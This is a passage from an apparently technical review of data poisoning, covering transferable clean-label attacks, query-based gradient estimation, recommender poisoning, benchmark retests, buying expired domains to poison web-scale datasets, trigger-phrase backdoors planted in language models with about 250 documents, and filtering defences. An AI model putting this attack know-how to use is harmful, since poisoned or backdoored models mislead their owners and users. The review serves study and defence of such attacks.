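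An attacker who knows nothing about the victim cannot tell which pattern to choose, because the best pattern depends on how the victim is trained. Chen and colleagues also attacked a pretrained face network whose owner retrained only the final layer. A faint random pattern worked better on this network, reaching 99.86 percent success with 11 poisons, compared with 97.43 percent with 115 poisons on the network trained from scratch. A faint cartoon cat worked better on the network trained from scratch, reaching 95.7 percent success with 230 poisons, compared with 92.7 percent with 1,154 poisons on the pretrained one.

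### What labels and test inputs replace

An attacker who chooses the labels does not need to know how the victim model represents images, because ordinary training teaches the model to associate the attacker's pattern with the chosen label. An attacker who also controls the test input can then add the same pattern to it, at full strength if necessary. StingRay's attacker can neither choose labels nor alter the test input, so its poisons must resemble the target in the victim model's own representation.

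*Diversity Matters* (2026) describes an attacker with similar powers. The attacker relabels images and adds a trigger to them, but knows nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure. The attacker uses a public pretrained network only to choose which images to poison. Unlike Chen and colleagues' attacker, this one has the victim's clean training set.

A surrogate model is more useful when the attacker does not control the labels, but it is not essential. *Checkerboard* reports that most of the strongest clean-label backdoor attacks train a surrogate or optimise the trigger. Its own attack instead calculates the trigger from a formula, under a general statistical assumption about natural images, and needs neither a surrogate nor the victim's data. The attacker still has to put the trigger on the test input. These comparisons are between separate experiments with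 different datasets and goals, so we cannot use them to estimate how many extra poisons an attacker needs to make up for losing control of the labels.

### Transfer since 2025

Earlier clean-label attacks on a single unmodified target, such as MetaPoison and Zhu and colleagues' convex polytope attack, only sometimes transferred to unfamiliar models. Xu and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker in their recent tests of gradient matching because, they note, attacks that rely on surrogate models perform far worse.

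Some recent attacks transfer almost perfectly. In *Osmosis Distillation* (2026), the attacker poisons a distilled dataset, a small synthetic set made to replace a much larger one, so that a model trained on it also performs a hidden task. Poisons made with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 98.81 percent of the time on a ResNet-18 and 97.90 percent on a DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture. But the model's owner trains mainly on data the attacker produced, so this attacker has far more influence than one who alters 1 percent of CIFAR-10.

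A surrogate's errors also matter less when the attack relies on it for less. *CBV* (2026) plants clean-label backdoors in models that process images and text together. It uses a surrogate to find the important regions of an image, which guide where to make the changes. Four surrogates highlighted somewhat different regions, but this had a negligible effect on the attack's success.

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses a surrogate only to choose which training texts to poison. The choices transferred well between BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three related language models that use the transformer architecture. They generally worked less well when the surrogate was an LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, most clearly on film reviews. Architecture also mattered for evasion attacks in *Devling into Adversarial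 Transferability on Image Classification* (2026). One of the attacks compared did better on models with architectures similar to its surrogate's, but the best average result came from a method designed to reduce disagreement among several surrogates.

At least one attack on language models seems to work across different models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poison a victim's fine-tuning text by having another language model write it. They report that the attack works whichever model writes the text and whichever model trains on it, and that it can also plant behaviour that appears only in response to a password.

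## What can an attacker learn from the victim model's outputs?

A transfer attacker makes poisons without ever seeing how the victim model behaves. Many deployed models answer anyone who sends them an input, however, and an attacker can use the answers in three ways:

- Before making any poisons, the attacker can query the model and train a surrogate to imitate it.
- After the owner has retrained on the poisons, the attacker can query the new model to check whether they worked.
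- By comparing the outputs that follow from slightly different poisons, the attacker can estimate a gradient and improve the poisons without a surrogate.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

In the toy example with two class centres, an attacker who sees only class names can find the boundary by querying numbers between 1 and 9 and halving the interval each time. Ten queries locate it to within 0.01. Suppose the attacker moves the training number 8 down to 7 and the owner retrains. With ten more queries, the attacker finds that the boundary has fallen from 5 to about 4.83. The queries took almost no time, but the owner had to retrain once for the attacker to learn the effect of changing one number.

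An image has thousands of numbers. Let *F*(*x*) be the loss that the attacker wants to lower, as a function of an image *x* with *d* pixel values. Changing only the *j*-th value by a small amount *h* in each direction gives its slope:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\approx\frac{F(x+h\,e_j)-F(x-h\,e_j)}{2h}$$

Here *e*ⱼ is a change of 1 in that value and 0 in all the others. Estimating the whole gradient takes 2*d* evaluations of *F*. Mathematicians call such methods zeroth-order because they use only the function's values, not its derivatives.

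A common shortcut changes all the values at once, in *q* random directions *u*ᵢ of length 1:

$$\hat g=\frac{d}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{F(x+\mu u_i)-F(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

This takes only *q* + 1 evaluations. Suppose *x* has two values and the true gradient is (3, 4). If the first random direction is (1, 0), *F* rises at a rate of 3 and the estimate is 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). The direction (0, 1) gives the estimate (0, 8). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient.

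With few directions, the estimate is very noisy. If *q* is much smaller than *d*, the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is only about √(*q*/*d*). But for small μ the estimate almost never points away from the true gradient, because each direction contributes a term whose inner product with that gradient is positive or zero. An attacker who can take many small steps can therefore still make progress.

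### Poisoning a model without its gradients

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, used this estimator to poison logistic regression. They generated 1,000 random points with 100 features each, and labelled each point according to whether its features added up to a positive number, with a little noise. They trained on 700 points and tested on the other 300. The attacker added the same shift δ to 15 percent of the training points, or 105, and left their labels alone. The attack solves

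$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 2}\;\min_{\theta}\;\;g(\delta,\theta)=F_{\text{tr}}(\delta,\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

where *F*ₜᵣ is the training loss on the partly shifted data and λ sets the strength of regularisation. The attacker therefore tries to raise the lowest training loss the owner can reach, which is easier to optimise than the loss on clean test inputs. Because the attacker and the owner push the same quantity in opposite directions, the algorithm can alternate between them. It takes one step on δ to raise *g* and one step on θ to lower it, so it never has to finish training a model before changing the shift.

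The attack lowered test accuracy from 94 percent to below 70 percent, averaged over ten trials. A white-box version that used the true gradients did about as well, and the attack came close to it with only five random directions per gradient estimate. Poisoning 5 percent of the data also reduced accuracy considerably. The shift was large, since it could move every feature by up to two standard deviations.

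Liu and colleagues say the attacker has no knowledge of the training objective or the clean training data. But their algorithm needs the value of *g* for any shift and parameters the attacker chooses, and *g* includes the loss on the owner's private training points. For each estimate, the values at *x* and at the slightly moved points must also come from the same batch of 100 training examples, because differences between batches would otherwise outweigh the effect of the move. With five directions, each round uses six values for the shift and six for the parameters, so the 50,000 rounds use about 600,000 values.

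A real prediction service would not reveal what the loss on the training set would be under different parameters. It runs one set of parameters, which its owner chose, and returns a label or some scores for the input that the user sends. Someone who could find out the loss under other parameters would have something close to control of the training program. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020), a survey with a similar experiment, describes the attacker as having access only to the "victim model outputs", which makes the attack sound much more practical than it is.

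### The cost of retraining

A poison takes effect only when the owner retrains, so estimating a gradient from ordinary outputs takes far longer for poisoning than for evasion. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used two-sided differences to estimate gradients for evasion attacks on image classifiers that return confidence scores. The Inception-v3 network takes images with 268,203 values, so one full gradient needs 536,406 evaluations. Each evaluation takes tens of milliseconds, and at 20 milliseconds the full gradient takes about three hours. Chen and colleagues considered this too slow, so they updated a few pixels at a time. Their attack did about as well as a leading white-box attack.

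A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 evaluations, two per value. An evasion attack at 20 milliseconds per evaluation needs about two minutes. If each evaluation in a poisoning attack requires an hour of retraining, a single step for a single image takes 6,144 hours, or 256 days. One step for 50 poisons with separate perturbations would take 35 years, unless the attacker could have many models trained in parallel.

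Randomness in training makes the problem worse. Suppose that the target's loss varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 when the model is retrained on identical data, and that the attacker's small change to one pixel shifts the loss by 0.001. The attacker would have to train the model about 20,000 times with the change and 20,000 times without it just to make the random error as small as the effect.

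Estimating the gradient from ten random directions reduces the number of retrainings needed for a step on one CIFAR-10 image from 6,144 to 11. But the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is then only about √(10/3,072), or 0.06, so a small step lowers the loss only about 6 percent as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. Sharing one perturbation among all the poisons, as in the logistic regression experiment, also helps because the number of values to estimate no longer grows with the poison budget, but the attacker can then no longer fit each change to its own image.

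Evaluations take even less time if the owner freezes the feature extractor and retrains only the final layer. If retraining takes a second, 6,144 evaluations take 1 hour and 42 minutes. An attacker who has a copy of the extractor can calculate the gradient directly, so feedback would be most useful against a private extractor whose owner retrains the final layer often.

The attacker also has to get the owner to retrain. An attacker who knows that the victim uses a commercial training service could avoid this by paying the service to train models on similar data. Huang and colleagues trained 20 models on Google's service to test MetaPoison, but used the results only to measure success, not to improve the poisons.

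### Recommender systems

Feedback is easier to get from recommender systems, which suggest films, products or videos based on what users have chosen before. Anyone can open accounts, add data by clicking on items, and read the recommendations those accounts receive. Attackers usually want to promote one item, so they can measure success by how often it appears in those recommendations.

Attackers may get too little feedback from a recommender to learn from it directly. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker cannot make a platform retrain and doesn't know when it does. Retraining a recommender takes from a few hours to days, and platforms restrict how often users can get feedback. The paper's attack, LOKI, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, and this needs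 a lot of feedback. The program therefore practises on a simulator made of several recommenders, and influence functions are used to estimate the effect of each fake user without retraining. The paper assumes that the attacker has every user's full activity history, which is much more than recommendation lists reveal.

Other attacks learn from the live system. According to the review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), PoisonRec injects fake data into a recommender and uses the resulting rewards to adjust its strategy. The review notes that such methods learn inefficiently and unstably.

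*Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reduced the feedback an attacker needs by copying real users' histories from another platform. The attacker may inject at most 30 profiles to promote a film. After every three, the attacker checks the recommendations of 50 accounts set up in advance and uses the share that include the film as a reward. On one pair of film datasets, the share of users who saw the film in their top 20 rose from 3.8 to 26 percent. Without feedback, copying random profiles that contained the film and keeping 70 percent of each history raised it to 17.7 percent. On the other pair, it rose from 4.6 to 27 percent with feedback and to about 10 percent without.

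These results seem weaker given how the test worked. The evaluation ranked an item against 100 randomly chosen others, so an item in a random position would be in the top 20 about a fifth of the time. The attack had turned very unpopular films into roughly average ones. The recommender's weights also stayed fixed throughout. It accounts for new users by combining information from related users and items, so the copied profiles could affect its output immediately. Fan and colleagues therefore had feedback without retraining the model, and their results do not show how well the attack would work on a model that has to be retrained before new data affects it.

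### Using outputs to build a better copy

An attacker can avoid waiting for feedback by using the outputs to train a surrogate. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) does this without any of the victim's training data. The attacker starts with a random item, asks for recommendations, picks one from the list, adds it to the history and asks again. This produces sequences that resemble real users' behaviour. The attacker then trains a surrogate to rank items in the same order as the victim.

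When the attacker used 5,000 sequences and the surrogates had the same architecture as the victims, the two shared on average 57 percent of their top ten recommendations, compared with 45 percent when the attacker queried random sequences. The attacker makes more queries than there are sequences, because it collects a list of 100 items at every step of a sequence. For the film dataset, where sequences were up to 200 items long, 5,000 sequences could require a million lists.

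Yue and colleagues then used the surrogates to write histories for fake users, adding about 1 fake user for every 100 real ones. Each history alternates the items to promote with items that the surrogate considers unlikely to go with them, so that the retrained recommender learns to suggest the promoted items in almost any context. They measured success with a ranking score from 0 to 1, which is higher when an item is nearer the top. For moderately popular beauty products, retraining on the poisoned data raised the score from 0.030 to 0.309 on one recommender and from 0.027 to 0.135 on another. For moderately popular films, the gains were at most 0.033. Adding ten items to a user's own history, an attack that needs no retraining, raised the score for moderately popular films from below 0.04 to about 0.9. The surrogates were therefore much more useful for misleading the film recommenders at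 test time than for poisoning them.

In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) also train a surrogate to estimate how closely a recommender relates different items, then use the attacks they find on the surrogate against the original recommender.

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's outputs to choose poisons without training a surrogate. It attacks recommenders that generate the next item's code piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Each fake history consists of a few items, then a popular item that serves as the trigger, then the item to promote. Since many real users choose the popular item, the attacker doesn't have to alter anyone's history at test time. To choose the first few items, the attacker queries the unpoisoned model to find short lists after which it already recommends the trigger, and prefers lists of items that appear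 often in its answers.

The table compares this with fake histories that start with random items and need no queries. The figures are percentage-point increases in how often the promoted item appears in the top ten after a user has chosen the trigger.

| Dataset | Fake share of histories | No queries | With queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial products | 1% | 43.3 | 52.4 |
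| Office products | 0.5% | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Querying helped more at the smaller budget on both product datasets, and made almost no difference for office products at 1 percent. It also took few queries. On short videos at a budget of 0.5 percent, the increase was 18.4 points with 20 queries, 22.5 with 100, and 23.2 with the full search. The attacker never sees the retrained model, so the method needs no feedback on whether the poisons worked.

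### Scores or labels from image classifiers

*FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine learning systems, lists targeted poisoning separately for attackers who see the model's scores and those who see only its decisions. It also distinguishes attackers who get feedback during training from those who get it after deployment. These entries describe possible attackers, and few researchers, if any, seem to have tested such attacks on image classifiers since 2025.

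An attacker would learn considerably more from the victim's scores than from the target's label alone. In MetaPoison's two-step simulations, for example, the adversarial loss fell but the target did not change class. An attacker who saw the scores would know that the poisons were helping, but one who saw only the target's label would see no change. That attacker could query other images, such as blends of the target and a picture from the wanted class, to find where the label changes, as in the toy example. These queries would measure the effect of one set of poisons more precisely, but the attacker would still have to wait for another retraining to learn about the next set.

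## How realistic are the attackers and the success rates in published tests?

Researchers who invent a poisoning attack usually choose the victim's network, training recipe and target images themselves, and a different choice can change the success rate by tens of percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore tested six attacks on image classifiers under the same conditions.

### The benchmark

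Each trial used a randomly drawn target image, base class and set of base images, and every attack used the same draws. The perturbation size was 8. Each test had 100 trials, so a success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Some of the tests used a frozen feature extractor. In the original experiments, the victim had often pretrained on the same images it later trained on, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used different images for each stage. They pretrained on CIFAR-100 and then trained a new final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which were poisons. The attacker always had the parameters of one ResNet-18. The victim used either that network or one of two designs the attacker had not seen, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. In the tests that trained the victim from scratch, the attacker poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the results are averages over all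 three designs.

The table gives success rates in percent. A dash means Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test gradient matching in that case. In the two backdoor attacks, the attacker also puts a small patch on the test image.

| Attack | Frozen extractor, known network | Frozen extractor, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 |
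| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 |
| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | – | – | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 |

Bullseye polytope lost nine tenths of its success when the attacker did not know the network. (An appendix gives lower figures for feature collision, 16 and 3.5 percent, and for convex polytope, 24 and 4.5 percent.)

A success rate of 1 or 2 percent when the victim trains from scratch may not be due to the attack. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data misclassifies about 5 percent of CIFAR-10 test images. If those errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, the network would give a target the attacker's class by accident about 0.6 percent of the time. Gradient matching did far better than that, but its average combines rates of 45 percent on ResNet-18, 25 percent on MobileNetV2 and 8 percent on VGG11.

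The unknown-network column is for an attacker with only one surrogate. When Schwarzschild and colleagues computed feature collision poisons on several architectures at once, 50 poisons succeeded against unknown networks 19.5 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for poisons made on one network. With 250 poisons, the rates were 69 and 17 percent. But that budget seems unrealistic outside a laboratory, because it requires poisoning every training image of the base class.

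The ranking of attacks also depends on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44 percent of trials in which the victim trained from scratch, and gradient matching succeeded in 32 percent. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, too few to say which attack is better, but bullseye polytope clearly can succeed in this setting.

### Why earlier figures were higher

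Schwarzschild and colleagues also re-created the original set-ups, with random classes and 100 trials, and then changed one thing at a time. The table shows the results for feature collision and convex polytope, again in percent.

| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original, re-created | 92 | 88 |
| Pretraining with normalised and augmented images, Adam optimiser | 42 | 37 |
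| The same, but with stochastic gradient descent | 51 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (already the original) |
| Perturbation size of 8 | 7 | 80 |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 |
| Victim's network unknown | 4 | 16 |
| The class pair from the original paper | 80 | 83 |
| Target image mirrored at test time | 7 | 40 |

Adam and stochastic gradient descent are two rules for turning gradients into changes of the parameters, and the second is the usual choice for image networks. Switching to it hurt convex polytope badly but made no clear difference to feature collision, which had already lost half its success to normalisation and augmentation. (The main text gives 19 percent where the appendix table gives 12.)

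Feature collision depended most on the victim's architecture. The original tests fine-tuned a small and rather inaccurate network, and the attack almost stopped working against a ResNet-18. It also needed large changes to the images. Convex polytope needed neither the small network nor the large changes. It worked better when the victim had been pretrained on different data, perhaps because a feature extractor not trained on CIFAR-10 separates the CIFAR-10 classes less cleanly.

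In this test, attacks on the class pairs from the original papers succeeded slightly less often than attacks on random pairs, so the original pairs did not inflate the results. That may depend on the method, since Aghakhani and colleagues found frog to ship the easiest of all 90 pairs for the bullseye polytope attack. A success rate for one pair is a poor guide to the rates for others.

Mirroring the target stood in for photographing the same object again, which is impossible for the objects in CIFAR-10. The drop to 7 percent is a problem for an attacker who wants a physical car or bag misclassified and has only one picture of it. The test may exaggerate the problem, because these victims were trained without random flips and so had not learned to treat a picture and its mirror image alike. An attacker can compute poisons from several views of the object, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with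 some success.

### Retests since 2024

Newer tests mostly report higher success rates for attackers who know the victim's network and about the same rates for those who don't. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) reran the benchmark's attacks 100 times each with a perturbation size of 16, twice the benchmark's. Against an undefended victim whose network the attacker knew, feature collision succeeded 68.8 percent of the time, bullseye polytope 100 percent and convex polytope 12.2 percent. Against unknown networks, feature collision and convex polytope each succeeded 2.5 percent of the time and bullseye polytope 8 percent, so doubling the perturbation size did not help attackers who didn't know the network.

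Reported success rates for gradient matching vary widely when the victim model is trained from scratch. With 500 poisons and a perturbation size of 8 on a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded in 45 percent of the benchmark's trials. Han and colleagues followed the benchmark's settings in 2026 and got 75 percent, or 95 percent at size 16. They ran only 20 trials, which gives the 75 percent a standard error of about 10 points, but the 30-point gap is probably not due to chance alone. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded in 35 of 100 tests on CIFAR-10.

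The choice of targets could account for some of this spread, since gradient matching flips easy targets far more often than hard ones. Xu and colleagues measured that gap with the benchmark's own code. They argue that researchers should report results on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets mixes two very different cases. That is a sensible way to compare attacks, but a model's owner has more reason to look at the easiest targets, since an attacker who is free to choose will pick one of those.

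Zhao and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers still used different datasets and measures of success, and asked for common protocols, although the benchmark had offered one in 2021.

### Who can change the training data

All these tests begin with poisons already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could put them there. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because copyright, privacy and storage costs keep their makers from distributing the pictures. Each user downloads the images separately from the listed addresses. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses, while the captions in the list stay the same.

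Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets in 2022. They then worked out what share of the images an attacker could control by buying the cheapest expired domains first:

| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
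| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| FaceScrub (celebrity faces) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

An attacker could have controlled about 200,000 images in LAION-400M for $1,000. With $60, they could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01 percent of the dataset, for a year. Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of it for less than $1,000, because some domains had lapsed while its makers spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

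The attack reaches only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested whether control over the pictures alone is enough. They trained a model that matches images with text on LAION-400M, after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, in their own copy. Because the attacker could not edit captions, the researchers chose image addresses whose captions already named the class they wanted, on domains that cost $1,000 in total. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong class 60 percent of the time. A second version made an explicit-content filter flag a harmless picture more than 90 percent of the time.

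This attacker differs from the usual one in the clean-label literature in two ways. The attacker doesn't need to keep perturbations small, because at this scale nobody checks whether a picture still fits its caption. The attacker also knows most of the training data, because the list is public, but knows nothing about the model. It is therefore quite reasonable to assume that the attacker can train a surrogate on the victim's own data, at least when the victim uses an entire public dataset. Many people train on a filtered subset instead, and the attacker cannot be sure which pictures the filter will keep.

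There is no sign that anyone has used the method. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only one they found belonged to a domain reseller and returned advertisements. Six of the ten datasets have since added checksums, which let a downloader confirm that a file has not changed. Three large datasets released later did not include them.

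Someone who builds a small dataset with a search engine faces a weaker attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who owned that website could perhaps poison a tenth of one class. In a dataset with ten classes, that is 1 percent of the data, which matches the benchmark's budget. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, it is only 0.01 percent, far below the budgets in most papers.

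### A percentage or a number?

Those two cases have the same number of poisons per class but very different percentages, so it matters whether the number or the percentage determines success. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the percentage at 1 percent and found that success still varied with the size of the training set. As the set grew from 500 images to 50,000, convex polytope's success fell from 100 to 26 percent, while feature collision's rose from 46 to 78 percent and the clean-label backdoor's from 6 to 92 percent.

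The number of poisons alone is no better as a measure of these attacks, because clean images dilute the poisons. In the benchmark's frozen-extractor test, 250 feature collision poisons succeeded 93 percent of the time when the victim trained on 2,500 images and 14 percent of the time when it trained on 25,000. For convex polytope, the rates were 49 and 2 percent.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that clean training data barely diluted the poison in language models. Their study, a collaboration between Anthropic and two British institutes, is the source of the figure of 250 documents for a backdoor in text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. A model that learned the backdoor wrote gibberish whenever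 the trigger appeared in a prompt.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and proportionally more text for the larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor, although they made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any size. In a separate test, an existing model was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result.

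The difference from the image attacks probably comes from the trigger. Ordinary text almost never contains the attacker's phrase, so training on clean documents does little to undo the effect of the poisons. An unmodified target image has no trigger and resembles other pictures of its class, so training on those pictures pulls the prediction back to the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the number of poisons needed should also stay constant for image backdoors, but not for attacks on unmodified targets. Souly and colleagues tested neither case.

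When they continued training a poisoned model on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not check whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic adds in its own account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

Anthropic also calls it unrealistic at this scale to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. An earlier study assumed 0.1 percent, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would be 260 million word fragments, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. But in Anthropic's view, an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any chosen text into the training set. Someone who can guarantee that one web page gets in can make the page longer.

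### Access that researchers take for granted

In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) review published attacks on every stage of a language model's life, from the first training on web text to the documents it looks up while answering. They argue that most papers assume, without justification, that the attacker can insert or edit part of the data. In practice, developers filter web text heavily before training on it. They also keep the data for later stages private and have it written and checked under their own supervision. Even if poisoned data gets in, later training may erase its effect.

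The criticism is strongest for the later stages. For web text and images, the work on expired domains shows a very cheap way to plant poisons, and He, Xing and colleagues themselves cite it as the kind of evidence researchers should supply. That work does not settle whether the poisons would get past the filters. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training set, and a filter for low-quality text might well catch several hundred random word fragments in a row.

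Another common assumption is that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that many papers assume this because it lets the researchers check whether the attack works. An outsider cannot check this with the same confidence. The benchmark's results for unknown networks suggest how much this lack of knowledge can reduce an attack's success, at least for images.

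### The builder moves second

A poisoner also has to act before the model's builder does. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines what this means for people who perturb their own photographs. Two free tools, Fawkes and LowKey, slightly alter portraits before people post them, so that a face recognition system built from those portraits will fail to recognise the person in an ordinary photograph. This is similar to the idea behind unlearnable examples. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021.

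Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, the user posts newly perturbed pictures, and the company that scrapes them may train on everything it has collected so far. If the company finds a method that resists all perturbations up to some date, it can train on the pictures from before that date and ignore the rest, because faces change slowly and old pictures remain useful for years. The user cannot alter pictures the company already has, so each perturbation must fool every future model.

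Researchers tested tools that perturb people's photographs to protect them from facial recognition. They used photographs of 530 celebrities, letting one person at a time protect all their training pictures. An ordinary system misidentified protected people 55 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for everyone else. The researchers then acted as a company that knows about the tools. They ran other people's pictures through them and trained the system to treat the perturbed and original versions alike. After that, protected people were no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate detector picked out perturbed pictures with 99.8 percent precision.

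A company that has never heard of the tools can get much the same result by waiting for newer face recognition models. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the network it was designed against. The April 2021 version worked against several others, but it failed against MagFace, a newer face recognition model, and against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but not CLIP. Updating the tool did not help people who had used the old version. When half of a person's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new, the face recognition error rate was 6 percent even on the network the new version was designed against.

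A single unperturbed picture online was enough to defeat the protection, and most people already have unperturbed pictures online. The experiments used pre-aligned portraits, which may have made the company's job of recognising people easier. They also counted only the system's first guess, which makes the protection look more effective, since the police could work from a list of 50 candidates.

In evasion, the owner deploys a model first and the attacker then adapts the test input to it. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker commits first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This helps the defender less against a malicious poisoner than against someone protecting their photographs. A person's portraits must stay useless to every later model, whereas an attacker who wants one bag to pass a luggage scanner needs to corrupt only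 one training run, and the scanner's owner may have no reason to look for poisons. An attacker who takes over an expired domain can also replace the pictures hosted there whenever a better attack appears, although people who have already downloaded the dataset keep the old ones.

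## How can a model be defended when the attacker's knowledge is unknown?

A model's owner usually can't tell whether a poisoner had the network's exact weights, a rough surrogate or nothing, or whether they knew which defence to expect. Most defences against targeted poisoning look for a trace that known attacks leave in the data, such as an unusual position in feature space. They may fail against an attacker who knows about them and avoids leaving that trace. Fewer defences come with a certificate, a proof that no attacker can change a given prediction without altering more than some number of training examples.

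### Filters that look for poisons

One early filter, RONI (reject on negative impact), trains models with and without each new example and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) note that RONI relies on each poison lowering accuracy, so it could stop some availability attacks but failed against a targeted one. The single poisons in Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish experiment hardly changed test accuracy, and the StingRay attack discards any poison that would do much damage by itself. A filter that checked the prediction on the target would require the defender to know the target, and it could still miss poisons that work only in combination.

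*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes a filter that finds each training image's *k* nearest neighbours in feature space and discards the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. A poisoned frog whose features collide with an airplane's will have airplanes around it, so the filter should catch it. The paper reports that the filter found virtually all the poisons from two attacks and removed few clean images.

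Han and colleagues later got weaker results. With *k* set to the number of images per class, the filter caught an average of 19 to 219 of 500 poisons, depending on the attack and the perturbation size. The filter did worst on gradient matching, which does not try to move poisons towards the target in feature space. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) add in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that an attacker can break such filters by placing poisons near one another, so that each poison's neighbours share its label.

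De Gaspari and colleagues designed a filter that uses every depth of the network, for victims with a frozen feature extractor. The filter records the mean and variance of an image's values at each batch normalisation layer, which many networks contain. It averages these statistics over each class and discards any image that is closer to another class's average than to its own. A poison has to move towards the target's class to work, so one that passes the filter has probably failed. In their experiments, the filter beat earlier defences in both success rate and test accuracy. The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the training procedure and the extractor, but a poisoner who also knew the filter could try to match its averages.

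### Dropping isolated examples during training

Yang and colleagues first tried different combinations of 500 poisons to find the smallest set that still flipped the target. When the victim trained from scratch on gradient-matching poisons, about 8 percent of them, or 40, were responsible. When the victim trained only a final layer on bullseye polytope poisons, about 90 percent of the poisons were responsible. The share is smaller in training from scratch because a small perturbation can bring only a few images' gradients close to the target's in the large gradient space of a whole network.

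These effective poisons start from different base images and move towards the target's gradient along different paths. Their gradients therefore end up far from those of their own class and from one another. Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, drops examples that are isolated in this way:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose the 10 to 30 percent of examples whose gradients best represent the rest.
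3. Assign every other example to the nearest of these representatives.
4. Drop any representative that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Train for a few more epochs and repeat from step 2.

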